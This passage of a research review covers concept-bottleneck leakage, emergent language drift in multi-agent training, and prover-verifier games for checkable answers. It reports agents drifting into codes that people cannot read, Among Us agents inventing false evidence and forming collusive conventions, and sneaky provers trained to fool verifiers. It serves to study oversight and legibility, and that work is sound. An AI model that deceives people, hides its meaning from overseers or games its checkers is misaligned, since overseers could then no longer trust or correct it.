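Some leakage remains even at high λ. With λ = 100, the digit model still beats hard concepts by ten points, and with sequential training, the limit of infinite λ, it beats them by six. Part of that margin may reflect real uncertainty about the concepts, but ParityMNIST also used sequential training, and there the concepts could not help with the task. It seems that soft values always let through a little information about the image, and that at low λ the task loss adds a much larger leak. In one group of images from a reduced version of the digit task, yes-or-no concepts gave the right digit 45% of the time. Adding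 the soft value for "large length" raised this to 58% after sequential training, with a leak of 0.23 bits, and to 81% after joint training, with a leak of 0.97 bits.

The patient data are an exception. An ordinary classifier beats the hard concepts by ten points there, so the concepts clearly lack some useful information. But even at λ = 0.1 the joint model gains only about one point, so joint training doesn't always pass the missing information through the slots.

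When the labelled concepts don't fully determine the answer, a model can reduce its task loss by storing the missing information in the concept slots. Mahinpei and colleagues tested a small problem in which the answer depends on whether at least two of three hidden numbers are positive, and gave the model concept labels for only two of them. Those two numbers determine the answer when they have the same sign. Otherwise, both answers are equally likely, so the labels alone allow 75% accuracy. Joint models with λ at 0.1 or below exceeded 90%, and each of the two slots contained information about the unlabelled third number. When the researchers supplied labels for all three, each slot still contained information about the other two, but less of it. Ragkousis and Parbhoo saw the same pattern in the bird data, where measured leakage fell as they restored attributes.

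Technical choices unrelated to the concepts also affect leakage. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' artificial problems, the true concepts gave the right answer 74.5% of the time, while a sequential model reached 95.9%. Squashing the concept values into the range from 0 to 1 lowered the model's accuracy to 89.5%, because it distorted the layout of the data that the label predictor had been using. Makonnen and colleagues got higher leakage estimates with 50 concepts than with 200, and suggest that a narrower bottleneck may increase the potential for leakage.

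### When a correction makes things worse

On the x-rays, Koh and colleagues cut the error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3 by correcting just two concepts to their true values. With λ at 0.01, however, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error, because the label predictor had adapted to values that no longer matched the clinical features.

Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*. They sorted pictures of clothing into ten classes using eight broad categories such as "tops" and "shoes". Since T-shirts, pullovers and shirts are all tops, knowing the categories perfectly allows only 60% accuracy. A standard joint model scored 91%, with 97% of its concepts correct. As the researchers replaced its predicted categories with the true ones, accuracy fell to 60%.

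The striped-wing example shows why. Changing both 0.6 and 0.9 to the true value, 1, erases the difference that separated the two species. Nearly all of the clothing model's concepts were already right, so the corrections mostly changed their exact values rather than their yes-or-no content. The answer clearly depended on the slots, but on information in their exact values that no reader could see.

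### Remedies

Rounding is the simplest fix, and it removed the leak from ParityMNIST, but it also discards real uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which one class consists entirely of borderline cases, so uncertainty about the concept is the best clue to the answer. Rounded concepts scored only 52% on it. They then ran the concept predictor many times with random units switched off, rounded each result and averaged the votes. This raised the score to 95%, while the score on ParityMNIST stayed at 50%. When they averaged the probabilities without rounding them first, the ParityMNIST score went back up to 65%. The method looks promising, although they tried it only on small artificial problems and digits. Rounding is also less of a safeguard if the concept predictor learns from the task loss, because wrong concept predictions can still encode the answer, though these errors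 lower concept accuracy and so can be detected.

Separate training stops the leak only if it is fully separate. Sequential training doesn't stop it, because the label predictor learns from soft values and can pick up any information they contain. In independent training, the label predictor learns from human labels instead. On Ragkousis and Parbhoo's digits, independent training scored 45%, about the same as hard concepts. Koh and colleagues' independent x-ray model did slightly worse than their other models without corrections, but did best once they had corrected all ten concepts. Independent training loses more accuracy when concepts are missing, since nothing can make up for them.

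Kalampalikis and colleagues restrict which concepts can affect which answers. In their clothing model, the score for "T-shirt" can draw on "tops" but not on "shoes", so a code spread over all eight slots is of little use. With this restriction, accuracy dropped to 57%, just under the ceiling, and 99% of concepts were correct. When they lifted the restriction but kept their rules about how concepts relate to one another, accuracy rose to 68%. When they also dropped the rule that some categories, such as "clothes" and "goods", exclude each other, it returned to 90%. They count accuracy as leakage only if it is above what the true concepts allow. That measure would miss a leak that only compensated for mistakes elsewhere, and it can't detect any leak when the concepts are complete and the ceiling is 100%.

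A side channel is an extra, unlabelled route from the image to the answer. It is meant to carry missing information and leave the labelled slots clean. Mahinpei and colleagues added one free slot to their three-number problem, but it did not reliably pick up the missing number, and the labelled slots still carried traces of it. A side channel can protect the meaning of the slots, but it also reduces the model's reliance on them, and with a bigger one the model may stop using the concepts. Kalampalikis and colleagues counter this by randomly switching the whole side channel off during training, which forces the model to get what it can from the concepts. Their clothing model then reached 92%. The more often they switched the channel off, the larger the share of the prediction that came from the concepts and the more corrections helped. If the prediction comes entirely from the side channel,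 correcting the concepts changes nothing, even when they are perfectly accurate.

Penalties on leakage have a similar weakness. Concept whitening forces concept values to be uncorrelated. Mahinpei and colleagues could still predict each concept from the slots, or parts of the model, assigned to other concepts, partly because uncorrelated quantities can depend on each other, as a number and its square can. They recommend penalising all statistical dependence between slots when the concepts really are independent, but warn that a slot could still mix several independent factors. Penalising the leak itself can also backfire. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored several designs on how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the answer than the true ones do. A standard bottleneck scored 0.052. An energy-based design scored a near-perfect 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image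 and not from its concepts. The comparison used a single training run per design, but the low score follows from the design. A leakage score is informative only alongside evidence that the model uses its concepts.

### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real concept lists are almost always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. Lists that large pretrained models generate automatically are incomplete too. A model that uses only the concepts on an incomplete list will be inaccurate, and people won't use it.

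The paper defines leakage as benign if the model's concept representations carry the information about the answer that the named concepts lack, and if any information about a named concept sits in the part that a user changes when correcting that concept. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a further training loss, which is the error in the answer after setting every concept to its true value.

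The main test used a model with 22 attributes and 500 unlabelled units on the bird task. It identified 73% of the birds correctly, against 48% for an independent model without the extra units, and its concepts were almost as accurate as the independent model's. It also responded well to corrections. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each of the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same. Two independent models that differed only in their random seeds shared 4.5. Without the added loss, the overlap was 2.0.

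These results show that leakage does not always ruin corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that it sometimes does, and shows that several leaky designs hardly respond to corrections when concepts are missing. The added loss restored the response in the designs that were retrained.

The evidence that such models remain interpretable is weaker. Shared top weights show that the named attributes still count, but 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones, and the 25-point gain in accuracy must come from something other than the 22 attributes. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a leak-free model with an incomplete list of concepts also gives only a partial explanation, and is less accurate. Such a list does describe the bird only partially, but the leak-free model's answer follows from the listed concepts even when it is wrong, so a reader can reconstruct how the model reached it. Which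 model is better depends on what the concepts are for. The leaky model is better for a birdwatcher who wants a good identification and a chance to correct it, but not for a hospital that needs to rule out that the type of scanner influenced a diagnosis. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that worries about such shortcuts are legitimate, but considers the shortcuts a problem for neural networks in general.

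A leak in a named slot can also mislead readers in a way that a leak through the 500 unnamed units can't. Someone who sees a slot called "striped wings" won't expect it to encode the species. Much of what the paper defends is closer to a well-managed side channel than to the leak in ParityMNIST.

One of the paper's experiments removes the concept loss (λ = 0). Espinosa Zarlenga picked 22 units in an ordinary network, assigned each one an attribute, and trained the network to give the right answer when those units were set to the attributes' true values. No loss compared the units' predictions with the labels. The units still learned to track their attributes, scoring 81% on average, where guessing scores 50% and models with a concept loss score about 94%. Training still used the human labels, but as corrections that the network had to be able to use. A unit can therefore keep much of its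 meaning without a concept loss, provided that something else in training still depends on that meaning.

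## Do agents keep human language when only success is rewarded?

A concept slot comes with a human label, so researchers can check what it stands for. When two agents exchange messages to complete a task, the reward usually depends only on whether they succeed, so a message can have any meaning that lets them complete the task.

### Codes from nothing

In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) trained a questioner and an answerer that started with no language. The answerer saw one of 64 objects, which differed in colour, shape and style. The questioner had two rounds to find out two of these properties, with each agent sending one symbol at a time. The agents solved nearly all the cases they trained on in every version of the game.

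When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used a pair of symbols as a serial number for the whole object. The code had no entries for new objects, and the agents succeeded on only 26% of them. The researchers then allowed 3 symbols for questions and 12 for answers, enough for one symbol per property and one per value. The agents still didn't use them that way, and an answer's meaning depended on the question and the round. Symbols had stable meanings only when the researchers cut the answerer to 4 symbols and erased its memory between rounds. After that, the question X was always about colour, and the reply "1" to it always meant blue.

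Common words also tend to be short in human languages. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, had a speaker name 1,000 items, some far more common than others. The most common items got the longest messages, often the maximum of 30 symbols, because the listener could tell long messages apart more easily and the speaker wasn't penalized for length. Adding a length penalty restored the human pattern, but according to *LazImpa* (2020), agents don't learn an efficient code if the penalty comes too early.

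These constraints gave the codes some of the structure of human language, but the symbols did not carry the meanings of human words. A person could learn that X stood for a question about colour only by watching the agents use it.

### English as a go-between

Agents that start with English are a closer test of whether legibility lasts. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, built a translation game in which one agent turns a French sentence into English and another turns that English into German. Each agent was a small neural network that had learned its half of the job from human translations of TED talks. The researchers then trained the pair on photograph captions, using only the French and German versions. The second agent learned to produce the correct German from whatever English it received, and the first agent's reward was

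R = log p(German | message)

where p is the probability that the second agent gave to the correct German sentence. This reward doesn't depend on whether the message is good English. The photographs also have English captions written by people, so the researchers could measure how far the messages had moved away from human usage.

They then tried adding two more terms:

R = log p(German | message) + β₁ log p(message) + β₂ log p(photograph | message)

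The β₁ term rewards fluency, as scored by a language model trained on English text. This score doesn't depend on the French sentence, so a fluent sentence about democracy would earn the reward even if the French was about two elephants and a lion. The β₂ term provides visual grounding by rewarding messages that fit the given photograph, as scored by a model that matches captions to photographs.

The table gives BLEU scores, which range from 0 to 100 and measure how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one. The scores for agents trained with the reward are averages over three runs.

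| Training on captions | English | German |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| German agent only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both agents, task reward alone | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| With grounding | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| With language model (Wikipedia) | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| With language model (captions) | 25.1 | 27.7 |
| With both (Wikipedia) | 23.7 | 27.9 |
| With both (captions) | 26.2 | 27.9 |

The task reward alone raised the German score by eight points and more than halved the English score. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, one message began "a old teaching black watching on the table table table". The second agent still produced good German about an older man in black looking at the table, and its only mistake was a shirt instead of a jacket. In one run, the agents used "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human version had "child", although nothing in their training data linked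 the two words.

The language model helped preserve form more than meaning. When the human translation contained the word "to", agents with the task reward alone produced it 22% of the time, and adding the language model raised this to 55%. The figure for determiners such as "the" rose from 57% to 72%. But nouns (38% to 39%) and verbs (17% to 18%) barely changed, and adjectives fell from 32% to 21%. In the example above, the message became "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", which is nearly grammatical but omits the colour of the jacket. Grounding restored the word "black" and raised the overall figures to 26% for verbs and 33% for adjectives.

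Messages trained with the language model alone also scored slightly higher on fluency, as measured by a language model, than those trained with grounding as well, but they were further from the human translations. Someone who monitored only fluency would have preferred the worse messages. The size of grounding's benefit is uncertain, since it was only one or two BLEU points and separate runs often differed by as much. But the benefit appeared with all four language models that Lee and colleagues tried, and they found no cases like "punk" in the grounded agents.

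The agents that came closest to keeping English also translated into German better than those that lost it, probably because the constraints narrowed an enormous range of possible messages. Some of the drift still looks like selection, since the second agent loses little information without words such as "to". Replacing "child" with "punk" looks more like undirected drift, because "punk" has no obvious advantage.

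### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

Lazaridou and colleagues divide language drift into three types, and measured each in their picture game.

- **Structural drift** is a loss of fluency and grammar. They measured it by the log-probability of a message under a language model that never sees the picture.
- **Semantic drift** is a loss of literal truth about the target picture, as when "tree" came to mean the ground. They measured it with a language model that does see the picture, and by counting the words and three-word phrases that a message shares with human captions.
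- **Pragmatic drift** is a gap between what the message conveys to the trained listener and what it conveys to a person. They estimated it by comparing how often each picks the right picture.

Most of the speakers started from a model trained to caption pictures and were then trained together with a listener. In the table, a log-probability nearer zero means the language model assigns the message a higher probability. The last two columns show success on pairs of similar pictures, where guessing would score 50%.

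| Speaker | Log-probability | Log-probability given picture | Trained listener | Human listener |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Captions only, no task reward | −8.6 | −7.7 | 77% | 78% |
| Task reward, no KL penalty | −442 | −280 | 82% | 62% |
| Task reward, KL penalty | −11.8 | −10.8 | 79% | 69% |
| Task reward, caption loss × 0.1 | −18.1 | −19.7 | 94% | 71% |
| Task reward, caption loss × 1 | −10.7 | −10.6 | 90% | 69% |
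| Task reward, no language training | – | – | 98% | 50% |

Without the KL penalty, the speaker produced strings like "it is camping camping", and people understood it less often than they understood the original captioning model. The penalty restored most of the fluency but only about half of the lost human understanding. It also reduced the gap between the trained listener and people from 20 points to 10.

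Other speakers kept learning from human captions while they trained on the task. Raising the weight on the caption loss from 0.1 to 1 made their messages more probable under both language models, but people understood them no better. The measures of meaning also conflict here, because speakers trained with the lower weight produced messages that shared more words with human captions (78%, against 63% with the higher weight). A message in bad English, such as "mike is jenny on the the tent", can still contain the words a listener needs.

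The speaker that sent "Mike has a hat" could use only human captions of the target picture, so its drift was purely pragmatic. Lazaridou and colleagues varied how much of the system could adapt. When they trained only the part that chose a caption, people did slightly better than the trained listener (92% against 88%). When both agents could also change how they processed pictures, the trained listener reached 96% and people fell to 88%. Even then, the public meaning of the messages was nearly as useful as before.

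Apart from the speakers restricted to human captions, the ones people understood best left the captioning model unchanged. They generated 20 captions with it and learned only which one to send. People succeeded with these speakers 78% to 86% of the time, depending on the version. Training with a fixed listener also helped some speakers. Human success rose from 69% to 75% with the KL-penalised speaker, but fell from 71% to 68% with the speaker that had a caption weight of 0.1. A fixed listener is still an imperfect substitute for a person, since one speaker succeeded 93% of the time with the fixed listener but 86% of the time with people.

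### Seeded iterated learning

Linguists have found that a language often becomes more regular when each generation learns it from a limited number of examples. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020), Lu, Singhal and colleagues used this idea to preserve a language that agents already have, and applied their method to the translation game.

1. Start with a pair of pretrained agents, the students, and copy them to make a pair of teachers.
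2. Train the teachers on the task reward for 4,000 steps, during which their English may start to drift.
3. Have the French-to-English teacher translate sentences, always choosing its most likely next word, and train the matching student to imitate the results for 200 steps.
4. Hold that student fixed and train the English-to-German student for 300 steps to work with its messages.
5. Copy the students to make new teachers, and repeat.

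Step 3 is short so that the student learns the teacher's regular habits but not its oddities. In most rounds, the student's English was more fluent than its teacher's. A smaller game with an artificial language also supports this explanation. When the researchers had the student copy the teacher's full set of word probabilities, longer imitation made the student's language worse.

Lu and colleagues compared their method with supervised self-play, which keeps training the agents on human translations during the task. The weight α sets how much the loss on those translations counts. The table gives three measures: BLEU score, how improbable the English is under a language model (lower is more fluent), and how often another model picked the right photograph out of 20 using the English.

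| Training | German | English | Surprise | Right photograph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining only | 15.7 | 29.4 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Task reward alone | 27.1 | 14.5 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| Supervised self-play, α = 0.1 | 27.4 | 19.2 | 4.05 | 13.6% |
| Supervised self-play, α = 1 | 27.4 | 29.7 | 2.59 | 23.7% |
| Supervised self-play, α = 5 | 24.6 | 30.8 | 2.51 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.3 | 29.4 | 2.15 | 21.7% |

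Seeded iterated learning got the best German score and kept the English score at its starting level, even though it used no human-written English after pretraining. The English became more fluent than at the start, but no more useful for finding the photograph. For a caption about a man climbing a rock wall, the trained agent produced "a man that the datawall of the datad". The pretrained agent had already failed on this caption, producing "a man named after a rock man".

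Human judges confirmed only part of this ranking. They clearly preferred the English of agents trained with seeded iterated learning or supervised self-play to that of agents trained on the task reward alone. But the study was too small to establish a difference between either of the preferred groups and the pretrained agents.

In the most relevant test, Lu and colleagues stopped seeded iterated learning, which had protected the agents' English, after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary task training. Each time, the English score immediately began to fall sharply, while the German score kept rising. So even 60,000 steps of protected training did not make the agents' English stable under the task reward alone. The rising German score also suggests that some of the changes to their English helped with the task, though agents that kept their English had reached similar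 German scores.

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty for moving away from a language model trained on captions gave worse English and worse German than no penalty. They blame the part of the KL term that rewards varied output, since the results improved when they removed it. They report results for only one penalty strength and say that others did no better.

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) trained for longer in a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, and found that supervised self-play eventually fails. After about 150,000 steps the English score suddenly collapsed, even though the agents were still training on human translations. A larger α mostly delayed the collapse, and it also lowered the German score. Around the same time as the collapse, the updates that would improve the task score and those that would preserve English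 began to pull the network in opposite directions. One possible reason is that the human translations came from talks while the task used captions, but the experiments do not establish the cause.

The follow-up combined the two methods by training the teachers on human translations as well as the task. This supervised variant avoided the collapse, with a German score similar to the others and the highest English score. It also gave human translations a higher probability than plain seeded iterated learning did, but a lower one than supervised self-play did. Mixing human translations into the student's imitation data worked less well and was sensitive to the proportions.

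A simpler artificial language can also keep its intended meaning while supervision continues. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained small agents to use a human-defined language while hunting prey. When the researchers inserted messages such as "north", the agents usually became more likely to move that way. The effect was less clear for "west", because the agents already tended to go west without any message. So the agents relied on the messages and mostly interpreted them as a person would.

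### Agents built on language models

Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models together on a version of Among Us. Four crewmates try to finish tasks while a fifth player, the impostor, tries to kill them. When someone reports a body, the players discuss it in free text and vote to eject a suspect. Each crewmate started from a pretrained language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The reward depended on wins, completed tasks and, in the full version, how much a message raised the other crewmates' suspicion of the true impostor. A KL penalty discouraged the models from diverging from the original one.

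When that penalty was too weak, every model trained by reinforcement learning stopped using English within a few iterations, filled the discussions with random tokens and stopped improving. In the translation game, messages still worked after they drifted from human language, so this looks more like a breakdown than a useful private code. Sarkar and colleagues noticed this while developing their method, and don't say how strong the penalty had to be.

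Training all the crewmates at once also sometimes taught them to send blank lines and vote out whoever spoke, which was always the impostor. The crewmates won nearly every game this way at first, but the convention would fail against an impostor who knew it. Keeping one crewmate fixed prevented this, much as a fixed listener limits private conventions in the picture game. The models also began to put game commands into their discussions. To counter this, the researchers also trained them to predict their next observation in the game, which preserved their ability to model language.

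The final crewmates discussed suspects in readable English, but sometimes invented evidence against the real impostor. The reward depended on whether a message changed other players' beliefs in the right direction, not on whether it was true. A person could understand these messages and still form false beliefs about what had happened.

Training can also shorten messages without making them drift like this. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) trained language models to settle on shorter descriptions over repeated games, as people do. The models' messages became shorter and more stable as a game went on, and the models were about as accurate as the original ones. But the training aimed at human-like conventions, so the result is little evidence about what happens when only success is rewarded.

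*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) studied agents whose parameters never change, so any new language comes from what they read and write during the game. In the game, one agent observes the symptoms of a fictional alien, and the other has the instructions for treating it. Each character they send uses one second of the available time. The researchers tested three strong commercial models with 2,000 or 150 characters per round, with and without a free discussion between rounds.

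With a 2,000-character limit, the agents kept using English. With a 150-character limit and the discussions, they often invented codes, which differed from run to run. In one run, "@L12gA" stood for a 29-word instruction to play a gentle tone near all six faces of the alien, starting from the left. The codes had their own grammar, and agents could often use them for new combinations. Without the discussions, agents with the 150-character limit generally failed at the task. In Chaabouni and colleagues' game, pressure to be brief had made invented codes more like human language, but here it led agents away from a human language they already knew.

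The weaker open models that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested stayed close to English and never succeeded under the tight limit. But even with 2,000 characters they succeeded only 31% of the time, compared with 92% for the commercial models, so they may have lacked the general ability to do the task. One of them could partly learn a code that a stronger model had invented.

The experiment penalized messages by the character, but the cost of running a language model depends mainly on tokens, so the experiment may exaggerate how much a model gains by abandoning English. The agents could also agree on their codes in the discussions, so a person who could read those discussions would have a much better chance of understanding the messages than someone who saw only the messages.

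### From small games to large models

None of these studies varied the amount of human text in pretraining while keeping everything else the same, so they can't show how much adding text slows drift. The Among Us results suggest that more text isn't enough by itself to prevent drift, since those models had seen far more English than the translation agents and still lost English within a few iterations. The GlossoGen agents kept English when using it put them at no disadvantage, but they received no training that could have changed this habit.

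Lee and colleagues' language models offer indirect evidence about whether more human text helps. The model trained on image captions preserved English better than the one trained on Wikipedia, and combining all the text did no better than captions alone. Human text seems to help more when it resembles the task, although these comparisons concern the text used to train the models that supply the fluency reward, not the agents' own pretraining.

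The translation agents also started with limited English. They had learned it for one purpose and often made mistakes even before any task training. A large model uses the same words across many tasks, so a private meaning that helps with one task might cause errors in others. That could slow drift in large models, but only if their training still includes those other tasks.

Even within a single game, the amount of drift depends heavily on the training method. Task training lowered the English score by 15 points in Lee and colleagues' version of the translation game and by 6 in Lu and colleagues' version, which had a similar limit on message length but updated the agents differently. Neither figure can be used to predict how fast a large model would drift or how strong a KL penalty it would need.

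The games do support the more limited claim that rewarding only success at a task doesn't keep agents' language human, even when they start with a human language. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) draws the same conclusion for language-model agents trained to cooperate. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that rewarding only correct answers sets no upper limit on drift, while imitating fixed examples does. The proof applies to models of any size, but it shows how much drift training permits, not how far a real model will drift.

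## What does training for checkable answers preserve, and at what cost?

One possible remedy for language drift is to make the reward depend on a reader that can catch mistakes. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed a game with such a reader, based on the idea from complexity theory of a powerful, untrusted prover and a limited, trusted verifier. The prover argues for a given answer whether or not that answer is right, so its argument helps the verifier only as far as the verifier can check it independently. Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to language models that write solutions to grade-school maths problems.

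### How the game works

Kirchner and colleagues define checkability by two conditions. Completeness means the prover writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means no prover of the same kind can get the verifier to accept a wrong solution. Completeness alone is not enough, because a verifier that accepts everything also accepts every correct solution. Neural networks never meet either condition perfectly, so they aimed for high accuracy, acceptance of most correct solutions and resistance to a limited set of attacks.

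The prover is a single language model that plays two roles, depending on its prompt. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role it should write wrong solutions that convince the verifier. The prover makes several attempts at a problem in one role, and the verifier scores each of them. Let s be an attempt's score minus the average score for that group of attempts. The reward is then

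- s, if s is above zero and the solution suits the role
- −s, if s is above zero and the solution doesn't suit the role
- −1, if s is zero or below.

Suppose four attempts at a problem have these scores:

| Solution | s | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

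In the helpful role, a correct solution that the verifier finds unconvincing earns less than a wrong one that it finds slightly convincing. This departs from the theory behind the game, in which any solution that suits the role should earn more than any that doesn't. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that followed the theory more closely, but it worked less well. They suspect the two roles quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart that way and learned little about correctness. With the reward above, a small classifier could separate helpful from sneaky solutions almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but did little better than chance in the last.

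In each round, the verifier first learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the starting prover and from the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then trains by reinforcement learning against that verifier. If a trick fools the verifier in one round, the next verifier trains on examples of it, and the next prover has to find another.

The researchers reset both models to their starting weights before every round and changed only the verifier's training data. The final helpful prover therefore learned to write checkable solutions in a single run against one verifier, with nothing carried over from the training of earlier provers.

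### Rewarding only correct answers

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same starting model with a reward for correct answers and no verifier. Its accuracy rose well above its starting level. The model began to solve each question in several ways, which made its solutions longer, and the text later became largely unintelligible. Repeating the work may have helped it reach the right answer, in which case the solutions grew longer through selection rather than chance. At about 8,000 training steps, accuracy dropped sharply because the solutions had reached the maximum length.

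In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), human contractors judged solutions from the starting model and from the trained model after 3,000 and 7,000 steps. They had 45 seconds to judge each solution as a whole, without a calculator or scratch paper. They could reliably tell correct from incorrect solutions by the starting model, but they were noticeably slower and made nearly twice as many errors with the trained model's solutions. Their performance declined most on problems that the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

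The small KL penalty in this run did not prevent the loss of legibility. It also cannot explain why the provers in the game did better, because their penalty was equally small.

The size of the decline is harder to interpret. With a 45-second limit, contractors would probably make more mistakes on long solutions even if every line were clear. The researchers also left out problems where a prover's 128 attempts were all correct or all incorrect, which may have left the more accurate provers with harder problems. Neither point explains why the late solutions made so little sense.

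### What the game preserved

The main human study involved 75 contractors and produced 15,983 judgements. The researchers assigned solutions at random and didn't tell the contractors whether their judgements were right. Over successive rounds of the game, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end they judged these solutions as well as the starting model's, although the helpful prover solved substantially more problems. In one of OpenAI's examples, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. After five rounds the prover restated each fact just before using it.

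The prover's reward included no human judgements, so the contractors' improvement came from training the prover against a small language model. This result, which surprised Kirchner and colleagues, is the best evidence that a verifier can stand in for a person, though it comes from one set of fairly easy problems whose solutions follow a standard pattern. The researchers also needed to know the right answer to every training problem.

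The helpful prover was less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness, a difference known as the legibility tax. OpenAI reports that checkability training achieved about half of the accuracy improvement that correctness-only training did. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the two accuracies as 60% and 80%. Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, calls this kind of loss a performance tax and argues that companies in highly competitive markets can't accept much of it. A company that could gain 20 percentage points by dropping the verifier would have a strong reason to do so.

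Some of the lost accuracy may come from the training method rather than from legibility itself. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because it shared its parameters with the sneaky prover. The reward also penalized correct solutions that the verifier scored low. And the prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text, with no private space for rough work.

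The comparison also doesn't show whether the game is better than training for correctness for less time. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped the correctness-only run earlier, when the model's solutions were less accurate but more legible, and say they know of no principled way to choose when to stop. The contractors' accuracy had already fallen by step 3,000, but an earlier version of the model might have compared well with the helpful prover.

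The game also made the verifiers harder to fool. The researchers trained new provers purely to attack them, for up to 8,000 steps. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute resisted every attack after the first round, while one with a thousandth remained vulnerable for several rounds.

The sneaky prover's mistakes changed too. In an early round, it followed the right steps for the problem about Shawna's father but calculated 5 × 9 as 36. In a later round, its arithmetic was right, but it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three and concluded the father was 75.

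Kirchner and colleagues report that people found the later mistakes harder to spot, but they describe the pilot study behind this result as potentially flawed. Ten contractors judged solutions over about a month, with one minute per solution, and saw the rounds in order. If they tired or lost interest, they would have done worse on the later rounds even if the mistakes had not become subtler. If they improved with practice, the study would have understated how much harder the mistakes became to spot.

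The pilot also supplied the human results for provers trained only to convince the verifier, with no reward for being right. The contractors judged these provers' solutions no more accurately in later rounds, even though the verifiers became somewhat harder to fool. This suggests that a more robust verifier is not enough to make solutions clearer to people, but the evidence is weak because of the order of the rounds. The main study used different contractors' judgements and a random order, so these flaws don't affect its results for the helpful prover.

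### How capable should the verifier be?

Kirchner and colleagues varied the verifier's pretraining compute relative to the prover's. Training went similarly with verifiers from about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's size.

With a verifier at one ten-thousandth scale, training became unstable and produced weak provers that wrote badly. Asked for the age of Shawna's father, one prover wrote many sentences about introducing "useful notations" and "useful naming conventions", and answered 385 dollars. Such a small verifier may be unable to check solutions, so the prover gains nothing by making its solutions clear.

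Training with a verifier the same size as the prover failed differently. The provers were accurate but their solutions were hard to read, and the verifier did not become harder to fool over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. A capable verifier may also follow text that a person can't, which puts less pressure on the prover to write for people. The human judgements for this case come from the pilot study. The researchers say that better training settings might have prevented the failures at both extremes.

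On these figures, a ratio of prover to verifier that worked could stop working if the prover grew tenfold while the verifier stayed the same. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found a related problem in models that had not trained against each other. They had 15 language models check one another's answers to maths, knowledge and reasoning problems. The stronger the model that wrote an answer, the less often the others caught its mistakes, and they accepted its correct answers only slightly more often. A more capable verifier helped on problems of medium difficulty but sometimes added almost nothing on very easy or very hard ones.

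But more accurate models don't always write reasoning that is harder to check. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave small models the start of a stronger model's reasoning and tested whether the small models could finish the problem. Across 12 reasoning models, more accurate ones tended to write reasoning that was less useful to the small models, but the correlation was only −0.39. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were among the most accurate models, yet ranked first and third for usefulness.

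Roytburg and colleagues also asked small models to judge whether complete solutions to maths problems were right. They scored the judgements from 0 to 1, combining the share of wrong solutions that the small models flagged with the share of flagged solutions that were actually wrong. On real mistakes, the small models scored 0.47 with reasoning from GPT-OSS-120B, 0.63 with reasoning from the smaller and less accurate GPT-OSS-20B, and above 0.8 with reasoning from Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1. The scores are not perfectly comparable, because the models that wrote the solutions may have failed on problems of different difficulty, and no people took part. But the spread suggests that training and style matter as well as capability.

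*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a prover, a model that writes proofs, with a verifier of the same size. The prover starts each round from the verifier's weights. The verifier, first trained on grades from mathematical experts, grades each proof 1, 0.5 or 0. To keep the verifier ahead of the prover, the researchers had it analyse difficult proofs many times and used the results as new training data. The final model fully solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition.

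This doesn't contradict Kirchner and colleagues, whose equal-sized verifier also produced accurate provers. The solutions in their study became less legible, but Shao and colleagues measured only whether proofs were correct. Experts could grade the best proofs, so those were at least intelligible, but nobody tested how quickly or reliably people could check them.

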